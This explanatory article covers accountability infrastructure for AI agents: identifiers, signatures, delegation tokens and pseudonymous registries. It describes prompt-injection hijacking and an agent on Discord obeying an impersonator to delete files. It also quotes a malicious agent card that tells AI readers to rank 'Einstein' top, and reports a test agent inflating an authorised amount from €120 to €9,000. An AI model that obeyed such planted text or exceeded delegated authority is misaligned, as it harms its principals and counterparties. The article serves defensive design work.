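# Agent identifiers, activity records and accountability infrastructure for AI agents

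## What is accountability infrastructure for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with limited supervision, such as buying goods, sending email, writing and running code, or bargaining with another agent. Accountability infrastructure consists of shared technical systems outside the agent that let other people find out which agent did something, on whose behalf it acted, and who is responsible for the result. Proposed systems include identifiers for agents, methods for an agent to prove whom it acts for, records of its activity, and registries that link it to a person or company. Most have older counterparts, such as licence plates, business registers and bank records.

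AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan, Wei and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). A court therefore cannot fine an agent, and responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation. Identifying which one can be difficult because even a simple task involves several parties.

### The parties behind one booking

Suppose an engineer at a firm in Lisbon asks an agent to book her a flight to Oslo and two nights in a hotel at the firm's expense. The *developer* is whoever built the AI system. This includes the company that trained the underlying model and often the people who wrote the scaffolding, the code that gives the model memory, tools and a way to plan. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to users, perhaps a travel start-up in this case. The *user* is the person who gives the instructions, here the engineer. The *principal* is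 the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. For this trip, that is the engineer's employer, but for a private holiday it would be the engineer herself. A *counterparty* is anyone or anything the agent deals with, such as the airline's website, the bank, or perhaps a second agent that the hotel runs to negotiate room rates.

These roles overlap in practice. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), an OpenAI white paper, gives the example of a scheduling assistant that an outside firm builds on OpenAI's model. OpenAI is the developer, and it shares the role of deployer with the firm.

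The engineer deals with an *instance*, one running copy of the agent with its own user, history, memory and tools. Thousands of other travellers may be using the same model at that moment through their own instances. Chan and colleagues compare an instance to a process on a computer, which is one run of a program that may have many runs at once. They add that an instance is an abstraction, since a single chip can serve many at the same time. If the agent starts another agent to compare hotels while it watches air fares, the second agent is a *sub-agent*. Each sub-agent can malfunction or be attacked separately, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created one. The instance is the most important unit for tracing, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that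 distinguish two otherwise identical agents, and links from each agent to its principal.

A hypothetical in the OpenAI paper shows how blame gets lost among these parties. A user outside Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld purchasing authority, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one human entity, whether a person or a company, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. This rule is a matter for law and contracts more than engineering, but nobody can apply it without knowing which agent acted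 and whose it was.

### Training the driver or building the road

Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. Much safety research instead tries to improve the agent itself, by fine-tuning a model, filtering its training data, writing instructions into its prompt or training it to resist manipulation. Chan and colleagues call these methods system-level interventions. They compare them to driver training, and infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras that affect everyone on the road, however well they learned to drive. The definition excludes the memory systems and cloud computers that an agent needs simply to run. It also excludes laws, though infrastructure may help to apply them.

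Infrastructure can constrain an agent because the agent needs other parties. Web browsers warn people about sites that do not use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and a certification system could similarly warn counterparties against dealing with an agent that lacks certain safeguards. Without being retrained, that agent would have fewer parties willing to deal with it, and so fewer chances to do damage.

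The traffic comparison makes the problem look a little easier than it is, because cars are easy to see and already carry plates. An agent clicking through an ordinary website can look much like a person or any other program, so a rule for agents may never be applied to it. The comparison is right that the two approaches are complements, as driving lessons and license plates are, and the 2025 paper also presents them that way.

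Training alone is not enough, even if models keep getting better. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues wrote that a developer could not guarantee how a model would behave once other companies and users had built on it. Models have improved enormously since then, but part of the difficulty has little to do with the quality of the model. One instance of a model holds the Lisbon firm's payment card, another has only a search tool, and a third runs under a prompt telling it to get the lowest price by any means. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that testing before release does not account for the fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding that deployers and users add afterwards.

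Outsiders can also hijack an instance. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as hidden text on a hotel's web page, to make it send the card details elsewhere. Developers can train models to resist this, but full resistance is hard to achieve, and Chan and colleagues expect companies to want other assurances before they give agents valuable work.

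Agents also interact with agents that other developers built. The Lisbon firm may pick the best-trained agent available and still have it negotiate with a hotel's agent whose developer was careless. The deployer of one agent does not normally see what happens inside another after a message passes between them, even if the message carried malicious code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that errors can spread and compound as agents interact. Behaviour that is harmless in one agent may also cause harm when many agents do it at once. For example, a single agent can refresh a fare page without causing trouble, but ten thousand doing so could bring the server down.

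The more faithfully an agent follows a swindler's instructions, the worse it is for the victim. Developers can train a model to refuse such instructions, but a swindler may look for a model that doesn't refuse.

These are reasons to doubt that training is sufficient, but they are not reasons to think that infrastructure will do better. An identifier does not stop a hijacked agent from paying a thief. It may help the bank freeze the right agent and help the firm learn what happened, and it may lead people who expect to be traced to take more care. That last effect reaches agents only through the people and companies behind them.

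### From attributability to infrastructure

The idea developed over about two years. The 2023 OpenAI paper listed attributability as one of seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. Shavit and colleagues argued that where nobody can prevent a harm directly, it may still be possible to deter it by making it likely that someone will trace it to the user. They suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the user and other parties who might have to answer for it. They thought it might be valuable to keep identification optional and allow anonymity in many circumstances, but a counterparty could demand the identifier before a payment or an exchange of private data. They expected bad actors to try to forge identifiers. They also recognized that identifiers would not help people who never had the chance to check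 them, such as the victims of a hacker who uses an agent to write an exploit.

The 2024 paper widened the aim from tracing culprits to what it called visibility, meaning information about who uses agents and where, why and how they use them. It assessed three measures.

- Agent identifiers indicate to certain parties whether an AI agent, and possibly which one, is involved in an interaction.
- Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer or a service provider can flag or stop some of it.
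- Activity logs are stored records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, which investigators can use afterwards to reconstruct events.

Chan and colleagues called for further study of how the three measures would work and how to limit their possible harms, especially loss of privacy and concentration of power. They did not advocate adopting any of the measures immediately. In a blog post summarising the paper, Chan added that information reduces risk only if someone can act on it quickly.

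By 2025 the proposal had expanded from monitoring agents to shaping what they can do and undoing some of their actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* divides this infrastructure into three functions. *Attribution* ties actions and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. In the Lisbon case, it would let the airline confirm that a real company is behind the booking, and perhaps see a verifiable statement of how the agent handles passport data. *Interaction* shapes how agents deal with others. Examples are a separate channel for agent traffic on the airline's site, an oversight layer that pauses any purchase above a set sum until the engineer approves it, common protocols for messages between agents, and devices such as escrow that make agents' promises to one another binding. *Response* detects and repairs harm through incident reports and through rollbacks, which void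 or reverse an agent's actions. For example, a bank can cancel a mistaken payment, but rollbacks can't undo harms such as physical injury.

The parts of this infrastructure differ in how much cooperation they need. A firm can benefit from an oversight layer that it alone installs, but an identifier is useless until other parties recognise it. Even so, Casper and colleagues found that by mid-2026 convergence was strongest around attribution, in the form of identity credentials made for agents, and judged the means of detecting and remedying harm less mature. Compliance was patchy, with some popular agents ignoring robots.txt, the file in which a website states what automated visitors may read.

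Credentials also can't identify an agent that presents none. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the evidence is then split between the harmed service, which sees the agent's behaviour, and the agent's supplier, which holds the logs linking it to an account. Neither can easily match its evidence to the other's, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found when each investigated one side of the same break-in. Human attackers pose the same problem, but agents make it more pressing because they act at machine speed across many services, sometimes when no operator intended harm.

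### Hashes, keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Many of these proposals rest on a handful of tools that phones and web browsers already use all day.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function turns input of any length into a string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in the engineer's itinerary gives a hash that looks nothing like the old one. With a sound function, nobody can in practice construct a different itinerary that has the original hash. Someone who kept only the hash can therefore tell later whether the document has changed, but not where.

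A *key pair* is two mathematically linked numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the *private key* secret and shares the *public key* freely. In a sound scheme, computing the private key from the public one would take too long to be practical.

To create a *digital signature* for a booking order, the agent's software hashes the order and combines the hash with the private key. The airline then checks the signature using the order and the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has altered the order since. It does not show who holds that key or whether a thief has copied it. It also does not show that the principal wanted the booking, since a hijacked agent can produce a valid signature.

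The airline needs a *certificate* to learn who holds a key. A certificate authority, which both sides trust, checks the holder's identity and signs a statement that the public key belongs to that company until a certain date. Websites use certificates to show that they control their addresses. A certificate is only as reliable as the authority's checks, and it covers only what it states, so a site with a valid certificate can still sell fake tickets. Writers on agents use *certification* more broadly, for any checkable statement about an agent's properties or behaviour, such as which tools it can reach.

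An *access token* gives an agent permission to use a service. The engineer logs in to her airline account and approves the agent's request, and the airline's server issues a string of characters that allows bookings on that account for, say, an hour. The agent presents the string with each request and never receives her password. OAuth is the usual protocol for this. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. Chan and colleagues point out that they are also specific to one service. The airline's token cannot link the agent's activity there to its activity at the hotel, or connect a sub-agent to the agent that started it.

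The cryptography behind digital signatures can weaken over time as researchers find new attacks. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that its researchers had used the Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in production. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography do not share the flaws. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether commonly used signature schemes are affected.

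Anyone building identity systems for agents now has to plan for replacing the algorithms inside them, because a signature proves little once others can forge it. Replacement tends to be slow when a system's users all depend on one another. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic. The protocol lets any network claim a route without proof. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version that verifies such claims.

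## What does an agent ID contain, and can it be forged?

An agent ID applies keys, signatures and certificates to one running agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a container for an *identifier* and *attributes*. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. The attributes are any information that could matter to someone dealing with that instance. An aircraft's tail number works similarly. The number means little by itself, but people can use it to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history, as well as facts about every aircraft of the same model.

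The attributes fall into four groups:

- behaviour, such as earlier incidents involving the agent
- properties, such as test results or a system card, the document in which a developer describes a system and its known limits
- context, such as the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) or the contents of its memory
- relations to other instances, such as the agent that started this one and any sub-agents it has started itself

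An attribute can be narrow or broad: an incident record might cover only the Lisbon engineer's booking agent, every agent she has ever run, or every instance of the same system. Some attributes should not go to everyone, so the issuer of the ID can show different attributes to different parties. A system prompt, for example, could contain signs that somebody has tampered with the agent, but also the engineer's private travel plans.

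Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start with a simple identifier in two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to each instance. The ID links to a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of related instances. They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and think services should still admit agents without an ID.

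### Why existing identifiers fall short

A name is easy to copy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker on the chat platform Discord took the display name of an agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation in the original channel because it checked the account's fixed user ID. In a different channel, it accepted the name and obeyed orders to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access. A name that a program states in a request to a website is no better evidence of identity, since any other program can send the same string.

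User accounts are harder to fake, but they don't distinguish between one user's agents. If the engineer has three agents working through her airline account, the airline sees one customer. NIST, the US standards agency, said in August 2026 that sharing credentials defeats their purpose, which is to establish who did what. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the strings that programs send to show they may use a service. Only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity.

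Even an unshared API key usually identifies a user or a device rather than a particular agent, and it works at only one service. IP addresses can change, and several internet users can share one. A watermark in a text or image can indicate that AI produced it, but normally contains no information about which system did. A deployer could put an ID inside a watermark, though it is unclear how well the watermark would survive attempts to remove it.

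### Three attacks on one ticket purchase

A counterparty that receives an ID needs four things to be true before it can rely on it:

- The ID is the same one that the issuer created.
- The issuer it names really did issue it.
- It belongs to the instance that the counterparty is dealing with.
- The counterparty trusts the issuer.

An attacker can try to break any of these except the counterparty's own trust. In *tampering*, the attacker alters an ID on its way to the counterparty. In *ID spoofing*, the attacker forges an ID and presents it as the issuer's. In *instance spoofing*, the attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. The passport equivalents are altering a page, printing a fake, and travelling on somebody else's passport.

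Suppose the engineer's agent is about to buy the Oslo ticket for €420, and the travel start-up that runs the agent also issues its ID. The steps below show how the purchase could go. Most of the defences come from the 2024 paper, and the challenge in step 4 follows *AgentDID* (2026), a protocol in which one agent tests another before dealing with it.

1. When the engineer opens a session, the start-up's software creates a key pair for the new instance. It then writes an ID containing the identifier, the instance's public key, the start-up's name, a link to the system card, a spending limit of €600 and an expiry time that evening. The start-up signs all of this with its own private key.
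2. The agent opens an encrypted connection to the airline and sends the ID. Someone on the network who tries to raise the limit to €6,000 will fail, because the connection protocol detects altered messages. The start-up's signature would also stop matching. This defeats tampering.
3. The airline takes the start-up's public key from a certificate and checks the signature on the ID. A swindler can write an ID with the start-up's name in it but cannot produce that signature. This defeats ID spoofing.
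4. The airline sends the agent a random number that it has never used before. The agent signs the number, the order and the airline's name with the instance's private key, and the airline checks the result against the public key in the ID. A thief could easily have copied the ID, since the agent shows it to everyone it deals with, but the thief does not have the private key. An old signature won't fit the new number either. This defeats instance spoofing.
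5. The airline confirms that the ID has not expired and that the start-up has not revoked it. It compares the price with the limit, sells the ticket and stores the ID with the booking. To learn whether the engineer's employer really granted that limit, it would also need a delegation token, a signed grant of authority from the principal.

Chan and colleagues also propose defending against instance spoofing by cryptographically binding the ID to each of the agent's outputs. They take the idea from C2PA, a standard for signed statements about where a picture or other content came from.

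All of this depends on keeping keys secret. An attacker cannot forge an agent's signature without the private key (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026), but a thief who has the instance's key can pose as the engineer's agent until the ID expires that evening. Theft of the start-up's own signing key is much worse, because the thief can issue valid IDs for agents that never existed, with any spending limit, until counterparties stop accepting that key.

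Several proposals aim to make agents' credentials harder to steal or less useful to a thief. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents from different organisations, the private key never leaves an isolated environment. A central registry signs each agent's identifier together with its public key and the maximum permissions it may ever use, so a thief could not expand those permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for cloud platforms to tie credentials to the environment in which the agent runs, so that a stolen credential won't work anywhere else. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends short-lived identities that depend on a signature of the agent's current code and model, with a new check at every critical operation.

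None of these measures deals well with a hijacked agent, which passes every check because it still has the right key, code and model. Otsuka and colleagues describe the general problem as authenticating the container of an identity without its content. A valid credential identifies an agent without showing what it is about to do.

A dishonest issuer can put false claims in an ID with a genuine signature. The start-up could write that a human approves every purchase above €200 when nobody does. Chan and colleagues set aside the questions of whom to trust and whether attributes are accurate, but they note that honest issuers also get things wrong. For example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card. They also warn that people may trust IDs too much. If a thief commits a crime under the engineer's ID, the engineer may lack the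 money or expertise to show that the system failed, so investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

### Who vouches for the claims?

The nearest thing to an agent ID in public use is the *agent card*. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025 to let agents from different organisations find and assign tasks to one another. The card is a file at a standard address on a website, where other agents can read it. Version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields, of which eight are required, including a name, a description and a list of skills. The signature field is optional, and *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) warns that an attacker who alters an unsigned card can impersonate the agent and intercept its work. A card also describes a whole service, which may run as thousands of instances, so it cannot identify which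 instance caused a problem.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. The public system is still tiny, though total use is probably higher because companies can also exchange cards privately or through registries. Two reviewers judged 282 of the cards harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency-analysis agent called Einstein, and its marketing text included an instruction to any AI reading it that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". A signature on the card would have confirmed who published it but would not have prevented it from containing that instruction.

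AI models can screen cards for suspicious or malicious content, with mixed results. In the same study, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 129 harmless cards, which would make it nearly useless for screening. The reviewers and the models judged only the text, and nobody tested whether the agents could do what their cards claimed.

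Cards are self-declared, so a counterparty may want certification from somebody else. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* treats the means of making, checking and revoking a claim as part of certification. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certificate might cover an agent's access to tools, its capabilities after users have modified it, how much it may do without human approval, and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. Whoever can see the relevant facts is the natural party to vouch for a claim, and the *Singapore Consensus* divides the work roughly this way. Model developers supply evidence of a model's origin and capabilities and announce significant changes, and deployers then renew the agent's credentials.

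Some claims about an agent cannot yet be verified. A certifier can read a configuration file and confirm that an agent has no access to a bank account, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will never break a safety rule, because no one yet knows how to give useful guarantees of that kind. Other claims can be checked, but only with extensive access. To certify that nobody has hijacked the engineer's agent, an auditor would have to read its whole interaction history, including everything she told it. Claims about future behaviour also become less reliable the longer an agent runs. Sometimes a counterparty can check the work directly instead, for example by running tests on code that the agent wrote.

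Certifiers have their own incentives, and the history of website privacy seals is discouraging. TRUSTe was the best-known seller of these seals. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared its members with other popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems tested sites by signing up for mailing lists and installing downloads. Untrustworthy sites made up 5.4% of those with the TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) and 2.5% of those without it (13,148 of 528,457), so visitors had reason to be more careful when they saw the seal.

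Edelman's test for a useful seal is that trustworthy sites must be likelier to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

On his figures, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have it. The difference remained when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail the tests. He attributes it to adverse selection, because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and TRUSTe made it easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It said it had revoked two certifications in ten years. Assuming that sites had not changed their behaviour in between, the share of untrustworthy members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006.

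The study has weaknesses. SiteAdvisor tested for spam and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not forbid, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. But a certifier that rejects 12% of applicants can still have worse members than average if the applicants are bad enough. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. The FTC (2015) approved a final settlement that barred the company from misrepresenting its certification process.

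BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and examined them in detail. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though three is too few for a statistically reliable comparison with uncertified sites. It also had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed to new applicants. Its difficulty keeping up is a worrying precedent for agents, which deployers can start by the thousand. Certifying each instance would have to be automatic, and automatic checks are better suited to verifying configurations and software versions than to judging whether an agent will behave well.

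### Copies, forks and mergers

Passports work partly because people cannot duplicate themselves. An agent can split into two versions that develop separately (a fork), exist as several identical copies (clones), or merge with another agent. It may also exist only for a moment. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) proposed in August that an ID protocol should work both for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and for agents that exist for 20 years.

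If someone copies the engineer's agent together with its private key, both copies can answer the airline's challenge in step 4, and the airline can't tell them apart. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that enforcing the uniqueness of an instance requires tying it to hardware. They also describe a scheme that puts a hash of the model and software version into the identity document, so that any modification invalidates the ID. This detects an altered copy but not an exact one, which has the same hash, and a routine update would require a new ID.

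Links between parent and child IDs help keep track of an agent's history. Chan and colleagues suggest rules for the common cases. Reloading a saved session keeps the old ID. If the engineer asks the agent to redo an answer and then continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the ancestor. If she and a colleague combine their agents to plan a joint trip, the combined agent gets a new ID with links to both, since the originals may keep running. The links are useful because both branches would inherit any instructions that a malicious web page had planted in the original session.

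Chan and colleagues illustrate the value of the links with a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to defraud people by phone, and it starts sub-agents with several deployers to make the calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues admit that tracing IP addresses might eventually lead to the same person, so the links may mainly save time.

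The scammer can break this chain in several ways. He can use deployers that do not issue IDs, or run the sub-agents on his own computers. He can copy a conversation by hand into a new session, which the deployer will take for a new agent with no ancestors. He can also write a program that combines answers from two deployers' agents, so neither deployer sees the combination. Deployers could look for suspicious similarities between sessions, but this means inspecting what users write, and Chan and colleagues would reserve it for high-stakes uses. Even without a scammer, if a sub-agent finishes its work and disappears in a second, its ID is no use unless someone has kept the record.

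Mistakes in the record system can also break the links. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that even when each record is correct, software can apply a different rule for what counts as the same thing than the one its operators declared. For instance, a registry's operators might declare that an agent keeps its identity when someone edits its prompt, while the software creates a new entry at every edit. The agent would then lose its incident history each time, and no individual entry would look wrong.

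### A registry of pseudonyms

Hadfield and colleagues describe a design meant to make agents traceable without naming their principals in every transaction. It came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. An agent registers its principal's name with a third-party registry, which then issues a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. The term comes from web login systems, where "pairwise" means each service sees a different identifier for the same user. The airline and the hotel would see unrelated strings for the engineer's agent. Neither string would reveal her employer, but either business could ask the registry to trace the agent if something went wrong.

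The agent also registers a *profile*, which it may allow counterparties to consult. The standard contents would be:

- a "bill of materials" covering the underlying models, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent
- the identity of the principal
- the scope of the agent's authority and who granted it
- further details that depend on the setting, such as what the agent is trying to achieve

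Checks are optional and come in tiers. A weather website might not check identity at all. A hotel might confirm only that the agent has an identifier, while a bank handling a large transfer might ask for the principal's name and proof of authority. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release it only through legal process after an agent has caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start building this from existing standards without a new law or government body.

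The design improves on an ID that carries all its information with it, because the hotel can get some assurance without learning who the engineer works for. But it loses one attraction of the 2024 proposal, under which several services could report the same malfunctioning agent under the same ID. With pairwise identifiers, an airline and a hotel that the same agent had cheated would see different IDs, and only the registry could connect their complaints. In this respect the identifier differs from a licence plate, to which Hadfield and colleagues compare it, because a plate shows the same number to everyone.

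The registry therefore has to be honest, competent and hard to break into. If it is paid by the people it registers, it will have some of TRUSTe's reasons not to look at them too closely, and the proposal does not specify who would pay. The proposal also leaves open how identifiers should pass from parent to child agents, even though it requires tracking an agent's genealogy. If the engineer's agent starts a thousand sub-agents to compare fares, her employer would need to know whether to register the sub-agents too.

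## How does an agent prove whom it acts for?

A genuine ID identifies the agent to the airline, but it does not show that the engineer wanted a ticket or that her employer agreed to pay. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *authentication*, which confirms who somebody is, from *authorisation*, which determines what they may do. When a guest checks in at a hotel, her passport authenticates her, and her key card authorises her to open one room until Sunday. With an agent, the hotel has to identify both the agent and the person it acts for, then work out how much of that person's authority the agent has.

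### Borrowing the user's login

The easiest way to let an agent buy a ticket is to give it the engineer's password, or to let it work in a browser where she has already logged in. The airline's log then records the agent's purchases under her name, and they look just like her own. If the agent books the wrong week, she cannot prove that it did, and she could also blame the agent for a mistake she made herself.

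South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login. Using the engineer's login also gives the agent far more power than it needs. It can cancel her other trips or change her contact details, and she may have to change her password to stop it.

The alternative is delegation, in which the agent gets its own token that records whom it acts for. Otsuka and colleagues explain how the agent obtains this "on behalf of" token. It presents its own credential and the engineer's token to the authorisation server, the part of a login system that issues access tokens. The server returns a new token with a "sub" field that identifies the engineer and an "act" field that identifies the agent. The airline can then log both identities, give the agent a lower spending limit than the engineer, and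 block the agent without locking her out.

### Three tokens for one agent

South and colleagues build their scheme on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the login system behind many "sign in with" buttons. In OpenID Connect, a company known as an OpenID provider checks a user's identity and vouches for her to other sites. A flight booking would go as follows:

1. The engineer logs in to her OpenID provider, which issues an *ID token* with information about her. Everyday logins already use this token.
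2. She registers the agent with the provider, or the travel start-up's software does so in the background when it creates the agent. The agent gets an *agent-ID token* containing its identifier and any other attributes of an agent ID that a service might want.
3. She signs a *delegation token* that authorises the agent to act for her. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It also states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.
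4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline. The airline verifies them with the provider, confirms that they belong together and compares the booking with the stated limits.

Because the engineer signs the delegation token herself, neither the agent nor the start-up can fabricate her permission. However, few people have knowingly signed anything with a private key, so software on her phone would probably have to do it for her, and she would have to trust that software to sign what it showed her.

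The token can also state what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that reads only text and logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as having the physician's abilities and returns a record that includes a video assessment. The agent makes its diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the standard warning that the agent did not use all the information. If the agent had presented a token stating this limitation, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

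Deciding what to write in a delegation token is harder than signing it. People give instructions in ordinary language, such as "help with the report but don't touch anything confidential", and two programs may disagree about what is confidential. South and colleagues therefore want most limits to apply to resources, such as folders, accounts or web addresses, in a format that conventional software can enforce. A language model would translate the user's instruction into that format, and the user would correct and approve the result. They leave the question of how reliable the translation is to future work.

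Users may also approve requests without reading them. South gives the example of an analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which the agent does through hundreds of operations in a few seconds. Asking her to approve each one would mostly teach her to click yes. The white paper suggests that users approve a budget or a general purpose in advance, and get a request on their phone only when the agent tries something unusual.

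*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard names for the contents of agents' tokens, so that services don't have to invent their own. A token must include the agent's type, model, provider and instance identifier, and identify who most recently delegated authority to the agent. An optional field lists every delegation, starting with the original user's, with the parties, time and permissions of each. Services need this list when agents delegate to other agents.

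### A chain of three grants

Suppose the engineer's next trip is to Chicago. She lets her agent spend up to $1,000 on flights and hotels over the next 24 hours. The agent looks for flights itself and starts a sub-agent to find a hotel. The sub-agent chooses the Lakeside and asks another company's booking agent to reserve a room there. The agent and sub-agent each pass on part of their authority.

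| Granted | From | To | Covers | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Engineer | Main agent | Flights and hotels | $1,000 | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Monday 10:00 | Main agent | Sub-agent | Hotels | $400 | Monday 12:00 |
| Monday 10:15 | Sub-agent | Booking agent | The Lakeside only | $400 | Monday 12:00 |

The sub-agent's grant to the booking agent adds only the name of the hotel, and keeps the $400 limit and the noon deadline. The rule behind the table is *scope attenuation*: an agent may pass on the permissions it has, or fewer, but never more. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the permissions in the three grants, then

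P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

and the spending limit at the end of the chain is the smallest one in it, min($1,000, $400, $400) = $400.

At 10:30, the booking agent tries to charge $450 for a room at the Lakeside and sends the chain of grants along with the charge. Under Nagabhushanaradhya's rules, the hotel's payment system would check that

- the grants are in chronological order
- it trusts whoever issued each of them
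- the recipient of each grant is the one who made the next
- no grant gives more permissions than its grantor had
- the charge meets every constraint in the chain
- any signatures on individual grants are valid
- the chain meets the hotel's own policy, such as a maximum length.

The charge exceeds the $400 constraint, so the hotel refuses it. The booking agent can ask for more, and the main agent may issue a new grant for $450 because that is within the $1,000 limit the engineer set. The booking agent cannot raise the limit itself. If it writes $500 into its own grant, that amount exceeds the $400 in the main agent's grant. If it also alters the main agent's grant, the main agent's signature no longer matches.

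*Bounded Agents*, a proposal from August 2026, points out that OAuth tokens can already list a series of agents acting for one another, but that nothing in the system computes and enforces a reduction in permissions at each step. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a signed record of each grant and its limits. The authorisation server signs every record. The delegating agent can also sign, and then neither could forge a grant alone. The draft covers only linear chains and leaves for later the case where two branches lead to the same agent.

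*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports a test of a chain that ran from a client, through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent, to an insurer's agent in a simulated medical reimbursement. Each request carried its sender's signature and a protected record of the authority behind it. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack, including forged senders, repeated requests and altered amounts. The attack that succeeded changed the patient's agent's grant to the hospital's agent so that it included permission to approve the reimbursement. The program that checked the path accepted the change because it checked only that the right agents appeared in the right order.

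Changing the record also takes a secret key, so an outsider could not have exploited that weakness alone, but the hospital's agent had the key. In a separate test, it raised the authorised maximum from €120 to €9,000, rebuilt the record and sent a properly signed request, which passed every check. The agents that wrote and verified the record all shared one key, so the insurer could tell that one of them had produced the record, but not that the amount was the original one. Donno and colleagues conclude that agents should pass the originator's signature down the chain, or that each agent should sign its own grant, as in the Chicago example. Their full set of checks took about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

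Even a chain that narrows at every step can allow too much in total. If the main agent starts three sub-agents and gives each of them $400 for hotels, every grant is within its $1,000 limit, but together they come to $1,200. Two charges of $225 would also get past a check that looks at one charge at a time. Preventing this requires a running total. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, report that *Bounded Agents* (2026) keeps one by tracking each session's history and budget, though its guarantee assumes that the system considers requests one by one. Doing so is easy enough on one server but much harder when several companies' agents are spending at once.

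### Withdrawing permission

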